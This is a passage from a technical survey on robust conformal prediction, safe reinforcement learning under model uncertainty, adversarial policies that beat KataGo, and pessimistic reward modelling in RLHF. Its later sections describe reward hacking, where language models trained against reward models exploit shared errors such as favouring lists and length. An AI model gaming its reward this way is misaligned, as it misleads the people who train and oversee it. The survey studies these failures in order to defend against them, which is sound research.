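Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid most of this work by choosing a network whose outputs can't change quickly. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. They build networks with $L=1$ and turn each label's output $f_y(x)$ into a score with a sigmoid function,

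$$s(x,y)=1-\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f_y(x)-b}{T}\right),$$

where the designer chooses the offset $b$ and the temperature $T$. The sigmoid's steepest slope is $1/(4T)$, so $M=\varepsilon/(4T)$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $T=0.1$, $M$ is 0.05. The bound is the same for every input, so the system needs only one run of the network and a subtraction.

They compared this method on ImageNet with the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), which usually gives tighter bounds than Gendler's. The target was 90% coverage against changes of up to 0.02:

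| | Smoothing | Verification | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 1,024 noisy copies per image | A solver run per test or calibration example | Almost none |
| Average set size | 1,000 labels | Too slow to run | 111 labels |
| Coverage | 100% | | 97.4% |
| Time per image | 7.92 seconds | | 0.012 seconds |

The smoothing method's 100% coverage is meaningless, since a set of all 1,000 labels always contains the right one. But the comparison isn't entirely even. The Lipschitz method's designers ran it, the two methods used different networks, and more noisy copies would have helped smoothing but taken even more time. Newer smoothing methods need fewer copies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses one per input.

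Even the better result is modest, with prediction sets averaging 111 labels to protect against a change of size 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size can alter a single colour value by about 5 of its 255 steps. On smaller datasets, Massena and colleagues also report smaller sets than either rival approach, with coverage closer to the target. Their method requires a network with a known and small Lipschitz constant. Networks built on attention, which include most of today's large models, generally have no such constant.

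### Measuring the damage instead

A hospital may prefer to keep its small, ordinary prediction sets and calculate how far an attack could lower their coverage. Massena and colleagues showed how to do this with a second batch of labelled examples. For each example, they check whether the true label would stay in the prediction set even if the attack raised its score by the full $M$. They then apply the same binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, adjusted to hold for every attack size at once.

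Suppose the true label would stay in the set for 4,200 of 5,000 examples. With a failure probability of 0.01%, the hospital can conclude that coverage under attack is at least 81%. The second set of examples is essential because reusing the calibration data can invalidate the guarantee. Massena and colleagues found that this had happened in two earlier papers, including Gendler's.

### Calibrating on attacked data

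A simpler defence is for the hospital to attack its own calibration examples before setting the threshold. If the real attacker uses the same method at the same strength, exchangeability holds again. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the strengths differ and found that a stronger calibration attack always raises coverage on the test data. For a 90% target, a suitable calibration attack strength keeps coverage between, for example, 87% and 93% over a range of test attacks. Strengthening the calibration attack shifts this range towards stronger attacks without widening it. A hospital that prepares for strong attacks will therefore give patients with untouched scans larger sets than they need.

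This approach doesn't require a special network or thousands of noisy copies, but it loses the worst-case guarantee. The theory covers only very small attacks, and the experiments used FGSM, which takes a single step. An attacker who searches harder within the same limit could raise the scores further than the calibration attack did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their work, where the defender has to know the attack in advance.

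An attacker may also tamper with the calibration data, which could shift the threshold for every later patient. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* derives more conservative thresholds for this case.

### Adversarial training and set size

Adversarial training makes sets much smaller under attack, but it can enlarge them on clean images. Liu and colleagues measured both, using 100 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the average number of labels per set:

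| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.03 | Nearly 10 | 2.39 | Nearly 100 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.62 | 3.10 | 6.19 | 23.79 |
| TRADES | 1.72 | 3.31 | 8.17 | 27.60 |

Cresswell cites these results as evidence that adversarial training makes models more uncertain even on clean data. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. On clean images, the sets from standard adversarial training had 97% coverage on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, above the 90% target, so a stricter threshold would have made them smaller. Qian and Xing argue that adversarial training shrinks prediction sets on attacked inputs, and the table shows the same effect.

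TRADES produced larger prediction sets than standard adversarial training, although it classified more attacked images correctly (32% compared with 28% on CIFAR-100). This is possible because set size depends on how far down the true label ranks, while accuracy depends only on whether it ranks first. Liu and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to images whose true label ranks near the top but not first and, in another version, penalised high-entropy predictions. On CIFAR-100, the entropy penalty reduced the average set size under attack from 23.8 labels to 22.1. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, the weighting reduced it from 43.2 to 35.4 but lowered robust accuracy by about two percentage points.

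Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that enlarges the sets directly. It looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_k \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right),$$

which is roughly the number of labels that the network rates at least as highly as the true label $y$. A set that contains the true label must also contain all of these. The attacker doesn't need to know the hospital's threshold or its target coverage, but does need to know the true label.

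They then trained networks against this attack. Each training batch supplied attacked images and a separate group for computing the threshold, and the loss rewarded small sets that kept the true label. On CIFAR-10, when they applied the new attack to both calibration and test images, the average set had 3.11 labels, compared with 4.02 for TRADES and 4.50 for standard adversarial training. Coverage was close to 90% for all three.

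The advantage mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100. Under the new attack, the sets averaged 32.1 labels with the new training and 32.3 with TRADES. Under ordinary PGD with 10 steps, TRADES had the smaller sets (32.1 compared with 33.9), and it also had smaller sets under three other attacks. These results don't support the claim by Bao and colleagues that their defence is consistently better. Their attack also isn't much stronger than PGD. Against TRADES on CIFAR-10, the sets averaged 4.02 labels under the new attack and 3.97 under PGD, and against their own defence the new attack was weaker than PGD.

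### Outside the guarantee

Certificates cover only the changes that their designer planned for. Cohen's and Massena's methods measure changes by Euclidean distance. An attack that alters every value of a standard ImageNet picture by the usual 8/255 has a Euclidean size of about 12. Cohen's largest radius was 3, and Massena's ImageNet test used 0.02. Rotating a scan slightly or covering part of it can produce an even larger Euclidean change.

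Natural shift causes the same problem without an attacker. If a new scanner changes the images, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the old calibration scores. A widened threshold helps only if each new image is within $\varepsilon$ of one that the old scanner might have produced. A visible change in contrast is far larger than the radii above, so the hospital would have to recalibrate on labelled scans from the new machine.

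Coverage can also be high on average but poor for particular patients. If 90% of patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and the rest to a group with 45%, the average is exactly 90%. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives both a 90% guarantee, but requires enough calibration examples from each. With only eight from the smaller group, the rank in step 2 is nine, which is more than the number of examples, so no threshold exists and the only set with a 90% guarantee contains every label.

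Cresswell warns that equal coverage may increase other inequalities. People make better decisions when they see smaller prediction sets, and the group with poor coverage needs larger ones to reach equal coverage. Patients in that group would then have the correct diagnosis in the set as often as other patients, but their doctors would get less help in finding it.

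## Safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics are uncertain

An agent's errors can build up because each action changes the state from which it must act next, whereas a classifier that misreads one scan leaves the next scan unchanged. If a robot's model of its own motion is off by one centimetre per step, always in the same direction, the robot may be half a metre from its predicted position after 50 steps. It may also have reached states where it has little data and its model is even less accurate.

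The agent's choices determine which data it collects. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that a corridor is safe, the robot will use the corridor, and a collision will expose the mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that the corridor is dangerous, the robot will stay away and never collect the data that would correct the prediction.

Uncertainty about a system's state and uncertainty about its dynamics can make each other worse. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, describe a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. The robot needs to know its position to diagnose the wheel, but it needs to know how the wheel behaves to work out its position. They tested a trained agent on a simulated two-legged walker. In one setting, hiding some sensors lowered performance by 19% and changing the dynamics lowered it by 27%, but doing both lowered it by 77%. That setting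 was unusually bad. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 settings.

### The constrained problem and the robust problem

Let $f$ be the dynamics, a function that gives the next state for each state and action, apart from random noise. Let $J_r(\pi,f)$ and $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under those dynamics, and let $f^*$ be the true dynamics. The constrained problem is

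$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,f^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(\pi,f^*)\le d .$$

It protects against policies that earn reward by causing harm, but solving it requires knowing $f^*$. The robust problem replaces $f^*$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal F$ of plausible models:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F} J_r(\pi,f).$$

This protects against losing reward because the model was wrong, but it limits harm only if harm lowers the reward. Both problems assume the reward is known, although a designer may be unsure about the reward too.

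Suppose a delivery robot has two possible policies, the floor may be dry or slippery, and the cost limit is 1:

| Policy | Reward, dry | Reward, slippery | Cost, dry | Cost, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 7 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A designer who assumes a dry floor and solves the constrained problem will choose the fast policy. The robust problem also favours it, because its worst reward is 9 and the slow policy's is 6. But on a slippery floor, the fast policy exceeds the cost limit. Safe reinforcement learning therefore often combines the two ideas by requiring

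$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

and maximising reward among the policies that satisfy this. Only the slow policy does.

### Building the uncertainty set

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how smooth the dynamics are. For each combination $z$ of state and action, it gives a mean prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which shrinks as the agent collects data nearby. The uncertainty set contains every function $f$ that satisfies

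$$|f(z)-\mu(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma(z)\qquad\text{for all } z.$$

If the mean prediction is 2 metres of robot movement, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\beta=3$, the set allows any distance from 1.7 to 2.3 metres. Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because the bounds must contain the true function everywhere, and after every update, with a specified probability.

Sui and colleagues (2015) used such bounds in SafeOpt, a method for tuning a system without trying dangerous settings. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries only those that meet the safety requirement even at the pessimistic end of the bounds. As the bounds narrow, more settings qualify. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) applied similar reasoning to dynamics, using a Lyapunov function. Its value is like the height of a ball in a bowl. If it decreases at every step, the system settles, as the ball does at the bottom. Their method treats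 a region as safe only if the function decreases there for every model within the bounds.

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so designers of more complex systems often use an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state. Each network is one plausible model of the dynamics, and the designer can simulate a policy in all of them. As with classifiers, the networks may all make the same mistake, in which case the true dynamics lie outside the set of models.

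Suppose five sampled models predict costs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 for a policy, and the limit is 1. The average is 0.88, so the policy passes a test based on the average but fails one based on the worst case. Each number is already an average over episodes, under a different model. If the fifth model is the true one, the policy will exceed the limit on average for as long as the robot uses it. Averaging the five numbers would be correct if they were the costs of typical episodes under known dynamics, because the limit applies to expected cost.

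The worst of five models is also only as informative as the sample. If 20% of plausible models resemble the fifth model, a random sample of five will include none of them 33% of the time.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many models are enough for a guarantee. Finding the highest cost over every function within the Gaussian-process bounds is generally intractable. They instead draw $M$ complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts, and require the policy to be safe in all of them. In each episode $n$, the algorithm takes three steps:

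1. Clip each sampled function to the current bounds, which gives $f_n^1,\dots,f_n^M$.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model $\mu_n$, subject to
$$J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for every } m,\qquad J_s(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma .$$
3. Run that policy for one episode and update the Gaussian process with the new data.

The first constraint keeps the cost below the limit by a margin $\Delta$ in every sampled model. The second makes the agent explore by requiring $J_s$, the total model uncertainty that the policy is expected to encounter, to be at least $d_\sigma$.

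Earlier methods added an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the designer had to tune its size. Requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty instead has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already visits enough uncertain states. The algorithm stops when no safe policy reaches the minimum, because the remaining uncertainty about every safe policy is then small. It returns the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

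The safety proof needs only one sampled function to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody has to know which one it is, because the policy is safe in all of them. The policy's true expected cost can exceed its cost in that function by at most

$$\Delta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the limit in advance makes up for this difference.

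The noise appears in the denominator for much the same reason that randomised smoothing works. If two models differ by much less than the noise, most next states could have come from either. The factor $T^2$ appears because errors build up over an episode, so doubling the episode's length quadruples the margin. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin down to 1 requires $\zeta=0.000005$, one twenty-thousandth of the noise.

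Such accuracy takes many samples. The probability that one random function is close enough is at least

$$\exp\bigl(-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))\bigr),$$

where $B$ limits how far the true dynamics may depart from the designer's initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With four state variables and $B=2$, the first term alone reduces this bound to about one in 3,000. The guarantee would then need about 8,900 samples to include a close one with 95% probability, and more once $\phi$ is counted.

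The safety theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian.
- The designer knows a valid bound $B$.
- At least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that the initial bounds allow.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning has an expected cost within the limit. If $B$ is too low, the true dynamics may lie outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

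With two further assumptions about smoothness, the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes and returns a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. If a robot can walk or run safely but falls at every speed in between, there is no guarantee that it will learn to run.

### Simulations and a real car

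Vignola and colleagues first tested the Gaussian-process version on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum without excessive speed and swinging up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far. In five runs of each task, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode and earned close to the best reward. When they enforced the limit only under the mean model, the agent exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum task, their method learned faster than the earlier ActSafe, which ignores reward for the first few episodes to explore.

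These experiments only approximate the theorem's conditions. They used 30 samples and penalties that discourage violations but do not rule them out. The main runs also drew a new random prediction at each step, whereas the theorem assumes that each simulation follows one sampled function throughout. In a separate comparison, simulations that each followed one function sampled from the initial Gaussian process also produced no violations. The results are good evidence for checking many models, but 30 samples may be too few for the formal guarantee.

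The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. It used an ensemble of five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorems don't apply. The ensemble first trained on 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car while it followed a safe but suboptimal policy. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the car improved its reward and kept the average energy lost within the limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

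Most of the safety in this test may have come from the recorded data. Without a reasonably accurate starting model, the assumption that some policy is safe under every plausible model would fail, and the agent would have no policy it could safely start with.

### Sensitivity as a stand-in for uncertainty

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, apply worst-case reasoning to the policy itself. Their method, sharpness-aware policy optimisation, treats a policy as uncertain if small changes to its parameters would make it much worse. Ordinary training computes the direction that most improves the policy and moves the parameters that way. SHAPO first makes a small change that worsens the policy, computes the improving direction from there, and applies it to the original parameters. This approximates

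$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\tilde\pi\in N(\pi)}\bigl[J_r(\tilde\pi)-\lambda J_c(\tilde\pi)\bigr],$$

where $N(\pi)$ contains policies that choose similar actions to $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of cost counts against reward. The method doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

SHAPO makes the agent move away from rare bad actions faster and towards rare good ones more slowly. Mani and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified analysis of an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice. In their example setting, the update is about 30% larger than usual if the action turns out worse than average, and about 24% smaller if it turns out better.

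The connection to epistemic uncertainty is looser. If uncertainty about the parameters follows a normal distribution that narrows with the number $n$ of independent samples, a change of size $\delta$ corresponds to a pessimistic percentile of the policy's performance, with $\delta=z^2/(2n)$, where $z$ is the matching point on the standard normal curve. In practice, nobody can estimate $n$ well, so the researchers mostly keep $\delta$ fixed. At $\delta=0.005$, this means planning for the worst 16% after 100 samples and the worst 0.08% after 1,000, so pessimism relative to the uncertainty grows as the agent learns. The researchers acknowledge this and tested a version that keeps the percentile fixed, which also outperformed ordinary training. SHAPO seems better described as a preference for stable policies than as a measure of what the agent has yet to learn.

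Adding SHAPO to existing algorithms improved safety, reward or both on two navigation and two running tasks, with five runs on each. It also reduced the cost of the worst episodes more consistently than the original algorithms did. The analysis explains why the updates are cautious, but unlike the analysis by Vignola and colleagues, it doesn't bound the cost of the policies the agent runs.

### Safe on average but not in the worst episodes

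An agent can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause serious harm in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. They propose also measuring the conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(100)}$ are the sorted costs of 100 episodes, this is

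$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1}=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)},$$

which is 100 in the example.

A worst-case constraint over models doesn't solve this problem. The policy in the example could have an average cost of 10 under every plausible model and still pass Vignola and colleagues' test. Their constraint protects against errors in the modeled dynamics, while a limit on the worst episodes protects against bad luck, such as an unusually difficult arrangement of obstacles.

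Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. On a task where the robot must reach a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 25, the results were:

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
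| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO fits the paper's title, and it earned very little reward. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit even on average, as did every algorithm tested on two harder navigation tasks. The standard algorithms had a more basic problem here because they failed to meet the limit they were designed for.

Stricter constraints didn't help on the navigation tasks, where reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. The four approaches tested included one that tells the agent how much of its cost budget remains and another that penalises the worst predicted outcomes. On running tasks, where cost means exceeding a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit and still earned high reward.

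The difference may lie in how often an agent can be both safe and successful. On one running task, all of a trained policy's episodes were safe, and most earned high reward. On a button-pressing task with hazards, only 7% of episodes were safe, so the worst 10% all exceeded the limit. But methods succeeded only on running tasks, so the cause could instead be some other difference between running and navigation.

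### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Designers use the same uncertainty estimate to steer an agent toward actions whose results it can't predict well, because they may lead to more reward, and away from those actions, because they may cause harm.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, show the optimistic use. They replace the estimated reward $r$ with

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\Bigr)r+\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\,E,$$

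where $E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about an action and $E_{\max}$ its largest possible value. Suppose $E_{\max}=1$ and the estimated reward is 0.5. If $E=0.9$, the action is worth 0.86 to the agent. If experience lowers $E$ to 0.1 and the estimated reward stays the same, the value falls to 0.46. Ma and Lee prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, this rule explores almost as efficiently as any algorithm can over the long run. But their setting has no cost, so the rule would encourage a robot to drive off a ledge that it had never tried.

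A cost limit requires the opposite calculation. If an action's estimated cost is 0.8, give or take 0.3, its pessimistic cost is 1.1, and a limit of 1 rules it out. The agent can't try that action to learn more about it, so it has to learn from similar actions that are allowed. If these reduce the uncertainty to 0.15, the pessimistic cost falls to 0.95 and the action becomes available. SafeOpt and the method of Vignola and colleagues expand their safe sets this way. However, an agent may never reach a good policy if no allowed action provides the information it needs.

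Some methods introduce pessimism only after collecting data. OQ-SAC, one algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming tested, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost during data collection, then trains its final policy with a penalty on the worst quarter of predicted cost outcomes. This is reasonable in a simulator, where collisions during training do no damage, but on a real robot the optimistic phase could cause the accidents that the final policy is meant to avoid.

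### When the uncertainty comes from an opponent

An opponent can search for situations that the agent's data don't cover, whereas natural dynamics don't adapt to exploit the agent's weaknesses. A slippery floor, for example, doesn't become more slippery because a robot's model is wrong about it, so earlier measurements remain useful. With an opponent, the uncertainty set must contain every strategy the opponent could use, and in a complex game nobody can check them all. Researchers instead train an adversary against the agent and measure how often it wins. As with robust accuracy, a better attack can show that the agent is weaker than it seemed.

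Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a search over possible continuations. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training and play it could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

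The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained another adversary, which found the cyclic attack. In this attack, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and failing to protect it from capture. Wang and colleagues showed that the adversaries are poor Go players that lose even to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, and human experts can learn to use the cyclic attack too.

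*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. New adversaries defeated all three. The table combines results from both studies. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and a few dozen visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

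| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, original | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | New cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% |
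| After nine rounds of training against adversaries | New cyclic variant | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training against adversaries | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences had some effect. With at least a little search, the version of KataGo trained over nine rounds won most games against the earlier adversaries, and more search made new attacks harder. But the adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much compute as the program it defeated. To a human player, the new cyclic attacks look much like the old ones and are no harder to stop. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training data without learning the general principle.

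The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the weakness is not specific to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may rarely meet the positions that expose its mistakes, so it may never collect the data to correct them.

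## Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain, and asking for help

The methods in the previous section mostly take the reward as given. But someone has to write the reward or train a model to predict it, and the result can be wrong in some situations. A policy trained to maximise a faulty reward tends to seek out the situations where the fault raises its score.

Suppose a language model answers questions and a second network, the reward model, scores the answers. The scores are accurate except for one answer in 1,000, which is bad but gets the top score. If the system generates a single answer, it gives a bad one 0.1% of the time. If it generates 1,000 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, it gives a bad answer 63% of the time.

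Selecting answers for high reward works like an adversarial attack, even though nobody intends harm, because it searches for inputs on which the reward model is wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a "semi-adversarial dynamic", and researchers call the result reward hacking. A reward model that is reliable on ordinary answers may therefore fail as a training target. Unlike in an adversarial attack, no fixed radius limits the search. Designers usually limit it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a strong penalty also prevents real improvement.

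### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, and to travel over dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she doesn't penalise it, and the robot may drive into lava when it later meets some.

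Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ count what the robot encounters there when it follows the written reward $\tilde w$, such as squares of dirt and grass. If $w$ is a candidate for the intended reward, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The lava count is zero, so this probability is the same whatever weight $w$ gives to lava. The written reward therefore provides no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

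The robot then samples several candidate rewards and plans for the worst one at each step. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 5, a lava square counts as −10 and the robot goes around it. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a lava detector. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

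This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, including things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward, and it assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes.

### Pessimism over several reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model trains to raise its score. Designers can train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. In this example, three reward models score three answers:

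| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10, 10, 2 | 7.33 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Answer B | 7, 6, 7 | 6.67 | 6 | 6.56 |
| Answer C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks A above B, although one model rates A very low. The minimum and the variance penalty rank B above A. But suppose C is a long, repetitive answer that deserves a 3, and all three models overrate it because it is long. Every rule then ranks C first, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

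The minimum also depends on the zero point of each model's scores, which is arbitrary. Reward models learn only which of two answers people prefer, so adding 10 to all of the third model's scores would leave its preferences unchanged. A's minimum would then be 10 and B's still 6, so A would rank higher. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by training each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in a pair close to zero.

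Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If $r$ is the uncertain reward, the pessimistic value is

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-r/\tau}\bigr].$$

The value is close to the mean when $\tau$ is large and close to the minimum when $\tau$ is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. If the three scores are equally likely, A gets 3.1 and B gets 6.5 at $\tau=1$, while at $\tau=20$ A gets 7.0 and B gets 6.7. The formula makes each rule's assumptions clear, but C still gets 9 at every $\tau$.

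### What the ensemble experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

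When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but choosing by its minimum score or with a variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

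Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

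They then compared ensembles on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Both ensembles in the table used the mean, which usually did about as well as any other rule, while the minimum did worse. These results may differ from Coste's because Eisenstein's system chose from at most 64 answers, so it had far fewer chances to find errors.

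Even the more diverse ensembles failed when their members shared a bias. About 8% of the answers in the training data for a helpful assistant contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and lost numerical details when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the answers into regions where all the models make the same mistake.

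Diversity among reward models matters because averaging does not remove the errors they share. If the errors of five models have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, averaging the models reduces the variance by only 16%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 20%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the way errors vary together to study when averaging helps, but does not claim that this fully describes an adversarial search. It cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, perhaps because all the models came from the same language model.

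Training a diverse ensemble takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less, including one whose members share most of a network and differ only in their final layers. By Eisenstein's reasoning, sharing more of the network should also make shared errors more likely.

### Penalties beyond disagreement

Disagreement among human raters can also be a sign that a reward may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where raters disagree, as well as where the reward models in the ensemble disagree. Rater disagreement can reveal a contested judgement even if every reward model has learned the same average opinion.

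*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty based on distance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features $h(x)$, and the learned weights may be wrong by any $\Delta$ with $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\le B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features in the starting model's answers. The true reward is then at least

$$r(x)-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h(x)} .$$

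The last factor resembles the Mahalanobis distance used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose $B=1$, answer C has a distance of 6, and answer B has a distance of 1. C's worst-case reward falls from 9 to 3, while B's falls from 6.67 to 5.67, so the rule chooses B even though the three reward models agree about C. The penalty can therefore catch an error that all three models share, but only if the features show that the answer is unusual. It also lowers the reward for good answers that are unlike the starting model's.

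### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

A pessimistic agent may never correct its mistakes, just as the robot that wrongly avoids a safe corridor may never learn that the corridor is safe. Asking for help, the agent's version of selective prediction, lets it learn about an action without trying it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analysed an idealised agent of this kind. It assigns probabilities to a list of world-models that predict observations and rewards, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $b$, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

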